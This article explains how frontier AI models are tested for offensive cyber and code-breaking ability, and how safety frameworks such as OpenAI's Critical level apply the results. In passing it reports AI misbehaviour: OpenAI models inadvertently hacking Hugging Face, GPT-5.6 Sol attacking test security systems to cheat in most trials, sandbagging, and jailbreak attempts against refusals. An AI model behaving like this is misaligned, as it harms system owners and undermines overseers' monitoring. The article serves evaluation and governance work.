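# Testing frontier AI models for offensive cyber and code-breaking ability, and what a single broken scheme proves

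## What is tested, and what it means to break a scheme

Developers of the most capable AI models, along with some government institutes, test whether those models can attack computer systems by finding flaws in software, taking over a network, or defeating the mathematics that keeps data secret. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with its model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a new attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures. The attack takes much less computation than earlier ones, and specialists had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. Because HAWK was only a candidate, the attack made no bank account or private message easier to reach. Whether the result shows that the model has a dangerous ability depends partly on what sort of flaw it found, and partly on what cryptographers mean when they call a scheme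 broken, which is often less than the word suggests.

### Flaws in code and flaws in mathematics

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make a system do something it should forbid. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard. A researcher who notices that a program mishandles very long file names may need weeks to use that flaw to take control of the machine, or may never manage it. So a model that lists plausible flaws has shown less ability than one that produces a working exploit.

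When a browser opens a secure page, it uses a digital signature scheme to check that the site is authentic, then a cipher to encrypt the traffic. Signature schemes and ciphers are cryptographic primitives, the basic algorithms on which larger systems are built. A primitive is a mathematical procedure, and its implementation is the code that carries it out. Most software takes that code from a shared library.

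A scheme can fail in its code or in its underlying mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview first found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries and later found flaws in the algorithms themselves. Maintainers can fix a coding error by patching the library and having users update, but no patch can repair a mathematical flaw, because every correct implementation inherits it. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), whose *CryptanalysisBench* tests AI models on code-breaking, point out that one such flaw simultaneously undermines every system built on the primitive. It may also expose data that people encrypted years ago, and the hardware and protocols that contain the primitive take years to replace.

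Mathematical flaws are not always more dangerous than coding errors. A coding error in a popular library can be usable the day someone finds it, whereas a mathematical flaw may only slightly reduce an impractical amount of computation. To tell whether the flaw makes an attack practical, one has to count the operations the attack still needs.

### Counting the work in bits

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has N bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^N operations, according to *security strength*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In practice, N is based on the best published attack, because nobody can count the operations in an unknown one.

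A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 585 years to break a 64-bit scheme. Removing one bit halves the time to about 292 years, and removing ten divides it by 1,024, to about seven months. A 40-bit scheme would take 18 minutes. A million such machines could break a 64-bit scheme in about five hours, but would need about ten quadrillion years to break a 128-bit one.

News that an attack "halves the bits" is easy to misread. Going from 128 bits to 127 is enough to halve the work, while going from 128 to 64 divides it by about 18 billion billion.

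The figure also depends on what counts as a step. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) compares two NIST documents from 2016 that rated the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same output from a 256-bit hash function. The August draft put it at 128 bits. The final text in December put it at 2^146 operations because NIST had switched to counting logic gates, although the attack was no harder than before. Besides time, some attacks need enormous memory, or data that no victim would ever supply. One line of attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under a single key.

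### Weakened variants and kinds of break

Few attacks on a serious cipher can run against the full design, so cryptographers study weakened variants with fewer rounds or smaller parameters. AES with a 128-bit key, for example, scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers track how many of those rounds the best attacks can break.

The rungs of this ladder are very unevenly spaced. Fluri and colleagues list the best known attacks on AES at roughly 2^40 steps for six rounds and 2^100 for seven, up from 2^16 for five. At a billion steps per second, the six-round attack takes 18 minutes and the seven-round attack takes 40 trillion years. An attacker who can break seven of the ten rounds is therefore not 70% of the way to reading anyone's traffic. Fluri and colleagues add that a technique that works on a small version may not carry over to the full one, and that for less familiar schemes,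 it is hard even to tell how much a variant has been weakened. Shrinking one parameter can make a design easy to break for reasons unrelated to its real strength.

A scheme comes with a security claim, for instance that nobody can forge a signature in fewer than 2^128 steps. An attack that disproves this claim breaks the scheme, even if no one could ever run it. An attack of 2^90 steps would break a 128-bit scheme, though the machine described above would need 39 billion years to run it. Cryptographers call such a break theoretical, and call an attack practical when someone can carry it out.

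Bernstein's survey of 69 post-quantum schemes (designs meant to withstand future quantum computers) counts a scheme as broken if a published attack on its smallest proposed parameters takes less computation than finding an AES-128 key by brute force. This definition covers both practical attacks and ones that no attacker could carry out. Attackers could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. EMBLEM also counts as broken, although by his estimate it fell only about seven bits short of its 143-bit target, a shortfall no attacker could have used. Giophantus counts as broken because attackers could tell apart encryptions of different messages far more often than chance allows. That breaks a security property the scheme was supposed to have, but it is not the same as recovering the secret key.

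The hash function SHA-1 went through most of these stages in public. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and an attacker breaks it by finding a collision, two files with the same fingerprint. For SHA-1, that should have taken about 2^80 hash computations. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) described an attack on the full function that needed fewer than 2^69, at least 2,000 times less work but still too much for anyone to attempt. Over the following years, other researchers produced real collisions for weakened versions with 64 of the function's 80 steps, then 70, 73 and 75. In 2017, a team produced a collision for full SHA-1, using work equivalent to about 2^63 computations of the function's core. Many users still relied on SHA-1 at that point, twelve years after the 2005 attack was published.

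A theoretical attack on the full scheme, a practical attack on a weakened variant and a practical attack on the full scheme are thus different achievements, and they differ in how far an outsider can trust them. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check a practical attack by running it, but experts have to check the analysis behind a claimed speed-up of an attack that takes too much computation to run. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a small version of the scheme that the designers had published as a challenge.

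*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary on the HAWK news, sorts cryptographic failures into implementation bugs, design weaknesses and practical breaks at full strength. These categories are useful, but they overlap, because a practical break at full strength is usually also a design weakness, only a much worse one. It is clearer to ask separately where the flaw lies (code or mathematics) and how far the attack reaches.

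### Competitions, and the fall of SIKE

Nobody can prove that a practical cipher or signature scheme will resist every future attack. Trust comes from failed attempts to break it, and the standards process exists to attract those attempts early. NIST set the pattern with the competition that produced AES in the late 1990s. Teams publish complete designs, rivals and outsiders attack them over several years and rounds, and NIST adopts one or more of the survivors. In its post-quantum competition, which opened in 2016, NIST required each team to summarise the known attacks on its own scheme and estimate how much computation they would take. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status Report on the Fourth Round* that NIST also looked for schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery could not leave it without a usable standard. HAWK was one of nine candidates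 in a later contest for additional signature schemes, and they faced about two more years of review, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*.

According to Bernstein (2023), researchers had broken 48% of the 69 original post-quantum submissions to NIST by late 2023. Of the schemes that were unbroken at the end of the first round, 25% were broken later. Among those that NIST picked for the second round, the figure was 36%, perhaps partly because cryptanalysts have more reason to work on schemes still under consideration. One of the later breaks let a single researcher recover a secret key for the signature scheme Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. Bernstein warns that these figures count only known breaks and that the true rates could be much higher.

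The best-known broken scheme is SIKE, which let two parties agree on a secret key over an open line. Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* lists designers from Amazon, Microsoft Research, several universities and elsewhere. They built SIKE on SIDH, a method two researchers proposed in 2011. SIKE passed three rounds of the post-quantum competition, and NIST advanced it to the fourth on 5 July 2022.

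Before the month was out, Castryck and Decru, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, had published a way to recover its secret keys. Doge Protocol, a member of NIST's public forum, reported in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) that the smallest parameters proposed for real use could be broken in about 62 minutes on one processor core. Two days later, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland stressed in a talk, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), that the attack was practical. The largest parameters took about 20 hours. Faster arithmetic in the underlying software cut these times, and Castryck and Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* reports ten minutes for the smallest set and three and a quarter hours for the largest. Later work by Decru and another researcher reduced the time for the largest to 11 seconds.

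SHA-1 was broken after a decade in which attacks gradually advanced from weakened variants, but SIKE had no such warning. It had been a leading candidate until its own designers told people not to use it, and attempts to repair it failed. The damage was limited because the attack depended on extra information in SIKE's public keys that many related schemes do not reveal.

Dustin Moody of NIST saw the episode as evidence that the evaluation process was working (Inside Quantum Technology, *Moody: Discrediting of SIKE shows PQC evaluation process is working*), but he also said that NIST had noticed no weaknesses in the scheme until the paper appeared. Both points seem worth keeping, because the review caught the flaw before adoption, but only after years without any hint of it. Bernstein is wary of concluding more from the case, because so few schemes reached the fourth round that one failure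 among them gives little information about how reliable NIST's choices are.

The precedent shows that a scheme like HAWK could fall late and suddenly to human researchers working without AI. It also shows that products may already use a scheme that is not yet a standard. The xx network, which runs an encrypted messenger, had already built SIDH into its product and had to tell users so in *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx messenger quantum security*.

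### Who runs the tests, and what they measure

Castryck and Decru were academics attacking a public target, but a wider range of groups test AI models. Developers run most of the tests, before and around a release. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, gives two reasons for testing code-breaking in particular: to learn what a model can do before the public has it, and to give defenders time to act on any weakness it finds. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run tests, and developers hire outside firms. Academics build many of the shared benchmarks, though not always independently of developers. *CryptanalysisBench* has eight authors, three of whom work at Anthropic, whose models are among those it ranks.

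Most of these are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do under stated conditions. What the public can do with the model also depends on which abilities the developer releases. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, at which extra safeguards apply. It still planned a broad release, but with the strongest cyber abilities limited to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

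Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could carry out such an attack, but not how often it will do so unasked.

Real harm also requires a target that people depend on, defences that fail, and either someone who wants the damage or a model that causes it by accident. The attack on HAWK took unusual ability, but people did not depend on HAWK. Exploiting an ordinary coding error in a library that millions of machines share takes far less skill, and can do damage until all of them are patched.

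## How safety frameworks define dangerous cyber ability

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A danger threshold is the level of ability at which extra safeguards apply. OpenAI has published two thresholds for offensive cyber ability, High and Critical, and its Astra model has reached Critical, the higher of the two. Anthropic's framework contains no cyber threshold, although the company blocks most cyber work on its public models.

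### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can mount. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (systems whose owners have made a fair effort to defend them) or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

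There are also two ways to reach Critical. The first is for a model with tools to find and build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits of all severity levels. It must do this in many critical systems that are hardened and in real-world use. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.) The second is for a model to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

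OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as High if it could lead to many more of the attacks that already happen, and as Critical if it could create threats without precedent. OpenAI says it fears that one actor with a Critical model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft, add protections against misuse before release, and add protections against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely in-house. At Critical, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which the text does not list. A critique from the same year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical capabilities and raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

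OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as attack exercises led by human experts or evaluations by outside firms. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework leaves the rating to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no score determines it alone. That is sensible when a benchmark may be flawed or out of date, but an outsider who knows every score still cannot predict the rating.

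OpenAI aims to test roughly what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It uses a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings, with the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

### Anthropic's safeguards without a threshold

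Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns offensive cyber ability. This may be because the RSP covers only the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

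Anthropic's generally available models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have safeguards that block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security professionals who pass vetting can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Under an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software.

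In practice, users of both companies' models meet similar restrictions, but OpenAI has published a description of dangerous ability that outsiders can hold it to, so people can argue about whether a given model fits it. The RSP does not oblige Anthropic to explain which ability has changed when it tightens or loosens its cyber safeguards. However, because those safeguards do not depend on a formal finding, Anthropic can add them without waiting for one.

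The RSP is also looser about evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, and commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months covering its evaluations, safeguards and reasoning.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its cyber threshold by uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. A model crosses the threshold if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. The natural test is to compare people working with the model to people working without it, whereas OpenAI's Critical level calls for a test of what the model can do alone.

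Neither OpenAI's cyber thresholds nor Anthropic's RSP mentions cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. OpenAI's wording might still cover some breaks. If a model found a practical attack on a cipher that banks use and turned it into a working exploit, the result would closely resemble a zero-day in a critical system. A theoretical break would be much harder to include because nobody can use it against a real system. So a model could become very good at finding theoretical breaks without approaching either level.

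### The inability argument

For several years, developers could avoid most of these questions. If a model cannot do a dangerous task, nobody needs to ask how well its safeguards work. OpenAI relied on this inability argument in its 2025 framework, writing that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy even without safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the argument a rule by letting the company release a model under its ordinary protections if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

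One working exploit proves that a model can write that exploit, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, a different prompt or more time.

A string of failures can be weak evidence that a model is unable to do a task. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. These attempts also test only one task under one set of conditions, while the inability argument has to cover every route to the harm, including routes the testers did not think of.

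A good inability argument therefore needs a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, a margin for better tools that may arrive after release, and some reason to believe that the model was trying. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than in real use, as a research concern, and it may assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability where it cannot overcome the problem. Testers can also make simpler mistakes. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

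Showing that a model has reached a threshold is easier than showing that it hasn't, but one success is not always enough. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in "many" systems, so testers need a range of successes. They also need to know how much help the model had.

In a growing number of cases, a developer can show neither that a model has the ability nor that it lacks it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Developers still make claims of inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but lists among its limitations that those abilities might be stronger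 than the company believes.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI was also left uncertain about Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. An uncertain result permits release if a company must prove that a model is dangerous before it acts, but calls for precautions if the company must prove that the model is safe. OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring at once, without waiting for a firm finding.

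OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that finding on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level. OpenAI quoted both routes to Critical in full but did not say which one applied to Astra. Its summary follows the first route, so the published evidence is worth checking against that route's wording.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. The clause on working zero-day exploits also requires the model to find the vulnerability itself. Because a model may have seen ExploitBench's answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which is better evidence for this clause than its perfect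 ExploitBench score.

To test a model against the clause on hardened, real-world, critical systems, testers need real software that its makers have worked hard to defend. A made-up program with a planted bug provides little evidence. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox (the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

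*Many.* Here the public evidence is thinner. One browser and one operating system are important targets, since so many people depend on them, but they are two targets. A test of this clause would need a broad sample of unrelated systems, along with the number of failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, comes closer. In its FrontierCyber suite, models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. (Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are probably only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

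Security teams grade the severity of flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. Both of Astra's attacks gained serious control over a machine, so they seem to cover the top of that scale well. Its zero score on Elite challenges may still count against the rating, depending on how one reads "all severity levels". If the phrase means that the model can produce exploits at each grade of severity, Astra may qualify, because a severe flaw can be easy to find. If it means every kind of exploit that an expert could produce, Astra falls short.

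The framework's condition is that the model works without human intervention. OpenAI describes Astra as working without a person "guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. A person could choose the target, set up the tools and step in twice without guiding each step. The strongest published results come from expert-led assessments, and OpenAI's summary does not separate the experts' contribution from the model's. Testers could determine whether the model needs human help by recording every human input, or by starting the model and leaving it alone.

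The second route calls for a different kind of test, in which the model receives a goal and has to plan an entire attack. On one such test, Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. The word "novel" is still hard to apply, because no automated score can measure novelty and experts may disagree about it.

The rating looks reasonable, though a strict reader could say the published evidence does not fully establish "many" or "without human intervention". A wrong "no" would probably do far more harm than a wrong "yes", so it makes sense that OpenAI did not insist on proof of every word.

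OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over a hardened simulated network. The Institute said this supported the rating.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company added because Astra might be Critical. It required its strictest isolation for work involving the model, and on 7 August it extended its monitoring, which already covered training runs and evaluations, to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being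 monitored. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

This was a slowdown, but the 2025 framework had called for a halt until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it had the safeguards by the time it did. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it already had a possibly Critical model and was still promising to revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

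OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. The Critical rating limited what the public could do with the model but did not prevent its release. After the first testers, OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to the model's advanced cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The V8 results describe the model with that special access, and ordinary users would have less access to those abilities.

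Other safeguards apply to everyone. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) says these include stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies. OpenAI also runs monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. They sometimes stop legitimate work, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes can include tasks unrelated to security.

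Once a model is rated Critical, its developer has to justify release by showing that the safeguards work, because the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities. This requires different tests. For one OpenAI evaluation, testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to ask for forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still has to rely on classifiers and account checks to stop the rest, about one request in twelve.

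OpenAI also tested what the model would do without a malicious user. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are evidence about propensity, which did not affect the cyber rating but matters a great deal once a model is this capable.

### What the law adds

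The frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessment of that risk when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets a financial threshold more than a hundred times higher. The cyberattacks SB 53 covers are those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a test in which an expert steers the model is less directly relevant than one in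 which the model works alone. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from the RSP, so the RSP's lack of cyber thresholds does not show what the company does under the law.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must assess "cyber offence" as one of four named risks for their most capable models, and must report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026). California allows 15 days for these reports. Developers still choose their own hacking tests and passing scores, because none of these rules prescribes them.

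## Tests of attacks on software and networks

Developers and government institutes mostly use three kinds of hacking test. Capture-the-flag puzzles test a single skill on a small, made-up target. Software-flaw benchmarks use real programs that once contained real vulnerabilities. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, a model has to carry out a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. Ranges are the most realistic but take by far the most work to build, so their results come from a handful of runs on one or two networks. A software benchmark can have more than a thousand tasks.

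### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the designer plants a weakness in a system and hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind it. The model gets access to the system and some tools, and succeeds if it submits the flag. A program can mark the answers, since a model will hardly ever have the flag without exploiting the weakness. The score is the share of puzzles solved, usually averaged over several attempts.

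Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, is now saturated, meaning that the best models all score near 100% and testers can no longer use it to tell which is better. Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle it was given at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a digest of the cyber results in the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release). Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of technical constraints.

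The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own puzzles, which range from "technical non-expert" to "expert" level. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These puzzles leave out most of what makes a real attack hard. The solver knows that an exploitable weakness exists, because the designer put it there. AISI points out that even its expert puzzles test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. Cybench takes its puzzles from past competitions, so the solutions may be in models' training data.

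Tests of single skills can still show that a model is much better at some skills than others. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of "Atomic Challenges". Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The range results below don't measure evasion, because no security team was watching any of those networks.

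### Known flaws in real software

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 vulnerabilities, none of them planted, from 188 widely used software projects. They took them from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and detects crashes.

For each task, the model receives a program's source code from just before a flaw was fixed, a working copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw's type, cause and rough location. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try inputs and see the results. It succeeds if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

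This rule makes it hard to score by luck or with a plausible-sounding answer. It also fails any attempt whose input crashes the fixed version, even if the input exposes a new flaw, which is arguably the greater achievement. Some models in the 2025 tests triggered a different flaw from the one described, and in ten cases nobody had reported it before.

The large number of tasks makes the scores more stable. If a model scores about 83% on 40 tasks, chance in the choice of tasks could easily shift its score by 12 percentage points either way. With 1,507 tasks, the margin is about two points.

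In 2025, the best combinations of model and scaffold solved about 20% of CyberGym. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that by April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 66.6%. Mythos Preview left about 250 tasks unsolved, half as many as Opus 4.6. The highest achievable score may be below 100%. Wang and colleagues checked 300 of their automated judgements by hand and found that about 4% of the descriptions that had passed the filter were not informative enough. CyberGym has little room left for higher scores, though it is not saturated like Cybench.

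A CyberGym score is also weak evidence of ability at several parts of an attacker's job. The headline scores come from a setting that gives the model a description of the flaw, which saves it most of the search. A harder setting omits the description. Success requires only a crash, not a working exploit. The benchmark covers only errors in how programs handle memory, mostly in C and C++. This is a sensible focus, since Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have attributed more than 70% of their severe flaws to such errors, but it excludes other mistakes, such as a website showing one customer another customer's account.

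The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025, so newer models may have been trained on the fixes. Wang and colleagues found no strong effect from this in the models they tested, but most current models were trained later, so the result may not hold for them.

Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a model has to find the flaw itself, produce an input that triggers it and then write a patch. The benchmark has 920 tasks, and the median program has 1,811 files and about 613,000 lines of code. In ExploitBench, according to the security company MindFort, success means running code of the attacker's choosing in real versions of Chrome, not just causing a crash.

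GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's version with more recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 42.4% on a third test, ExploitGym. The drop on the newer flaws is consistent with models having seen the older answers in training, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, perhaps because Chrome's defences have improved. It is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone. In either case, 39% is the better guide to what Astra could do with a flaw disclosed last month, and that is a high rate because an attacker needs only one success.

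Anthropic also reports results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and tests based on OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. Readers can use shared benchmarks to compare different companies' models if the companies run the benchmarks in similar ways.

### What Mythos Preview found in April 2026

Searching current software for new flaws avoids the main weakness of a benchmark built from old ones, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic relied heavily on such searches when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

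*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the general-purpose model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, with no human intervention after the first prompt. Earlier models could identify flaws but rarely exploited them. Anthropic (2026) said it started Project Glasswing because of these abilities. The project's eleven other founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

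Mozilla's April release of Firefox included 271 additional fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. That was more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

This is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, since Mozilla had to accept each one as worth fixing. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because a developer may fix a flaw that no attacker could have used. It also gives no success rate, because an open search has no fixed list of tasks, as a benchmark does, against which to count failures. Nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, and the number found depends on how much computing power and expert time was used. The count also doesn't show whether a different model with the same budget would have found more flaws in Firefox, or fewer.

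Some sceptics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relates one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This argument is weak because the benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. Two models that both score 100% on Cybench might be equally good, or one might be far better at everything Cybench omits. Settling the question required a harder test, which AISI had.

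### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. The model starts with access to the network and a machine with ordinary security tools, and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps across many machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

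A run counts as solved only if the model completes the whole chain, but testers also record how many steps it completed. Without this partial score, a model that always failed at step 31 would look the same as one that always failed at step 2. Even a model that is reliable at each step can rarely finish a long chain. If it got each step right 95% of the time and could not retry, it would finish all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, which helps a great deal.

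Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure gave little information about its ability to attack industrial ones. AISI later gave both ranges to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

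Ten runs per model were enough to show that both could finish a long attack on the range, but too few to rank them or settle the argument about GPT-5.5. One model succeeded six times and the other three. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time.

The Last Ones was also an easy target in some respects. AISI had built a route through the network, which had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools. A model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI then set out to build a harder range.

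### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, dedicated machines for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route, and AISI did not know in advance whether a way through existed. This makes a success more impressive, but it would have made a failure harder to interpret, because even a skilled attacker cannot break into a perfectly secure network.

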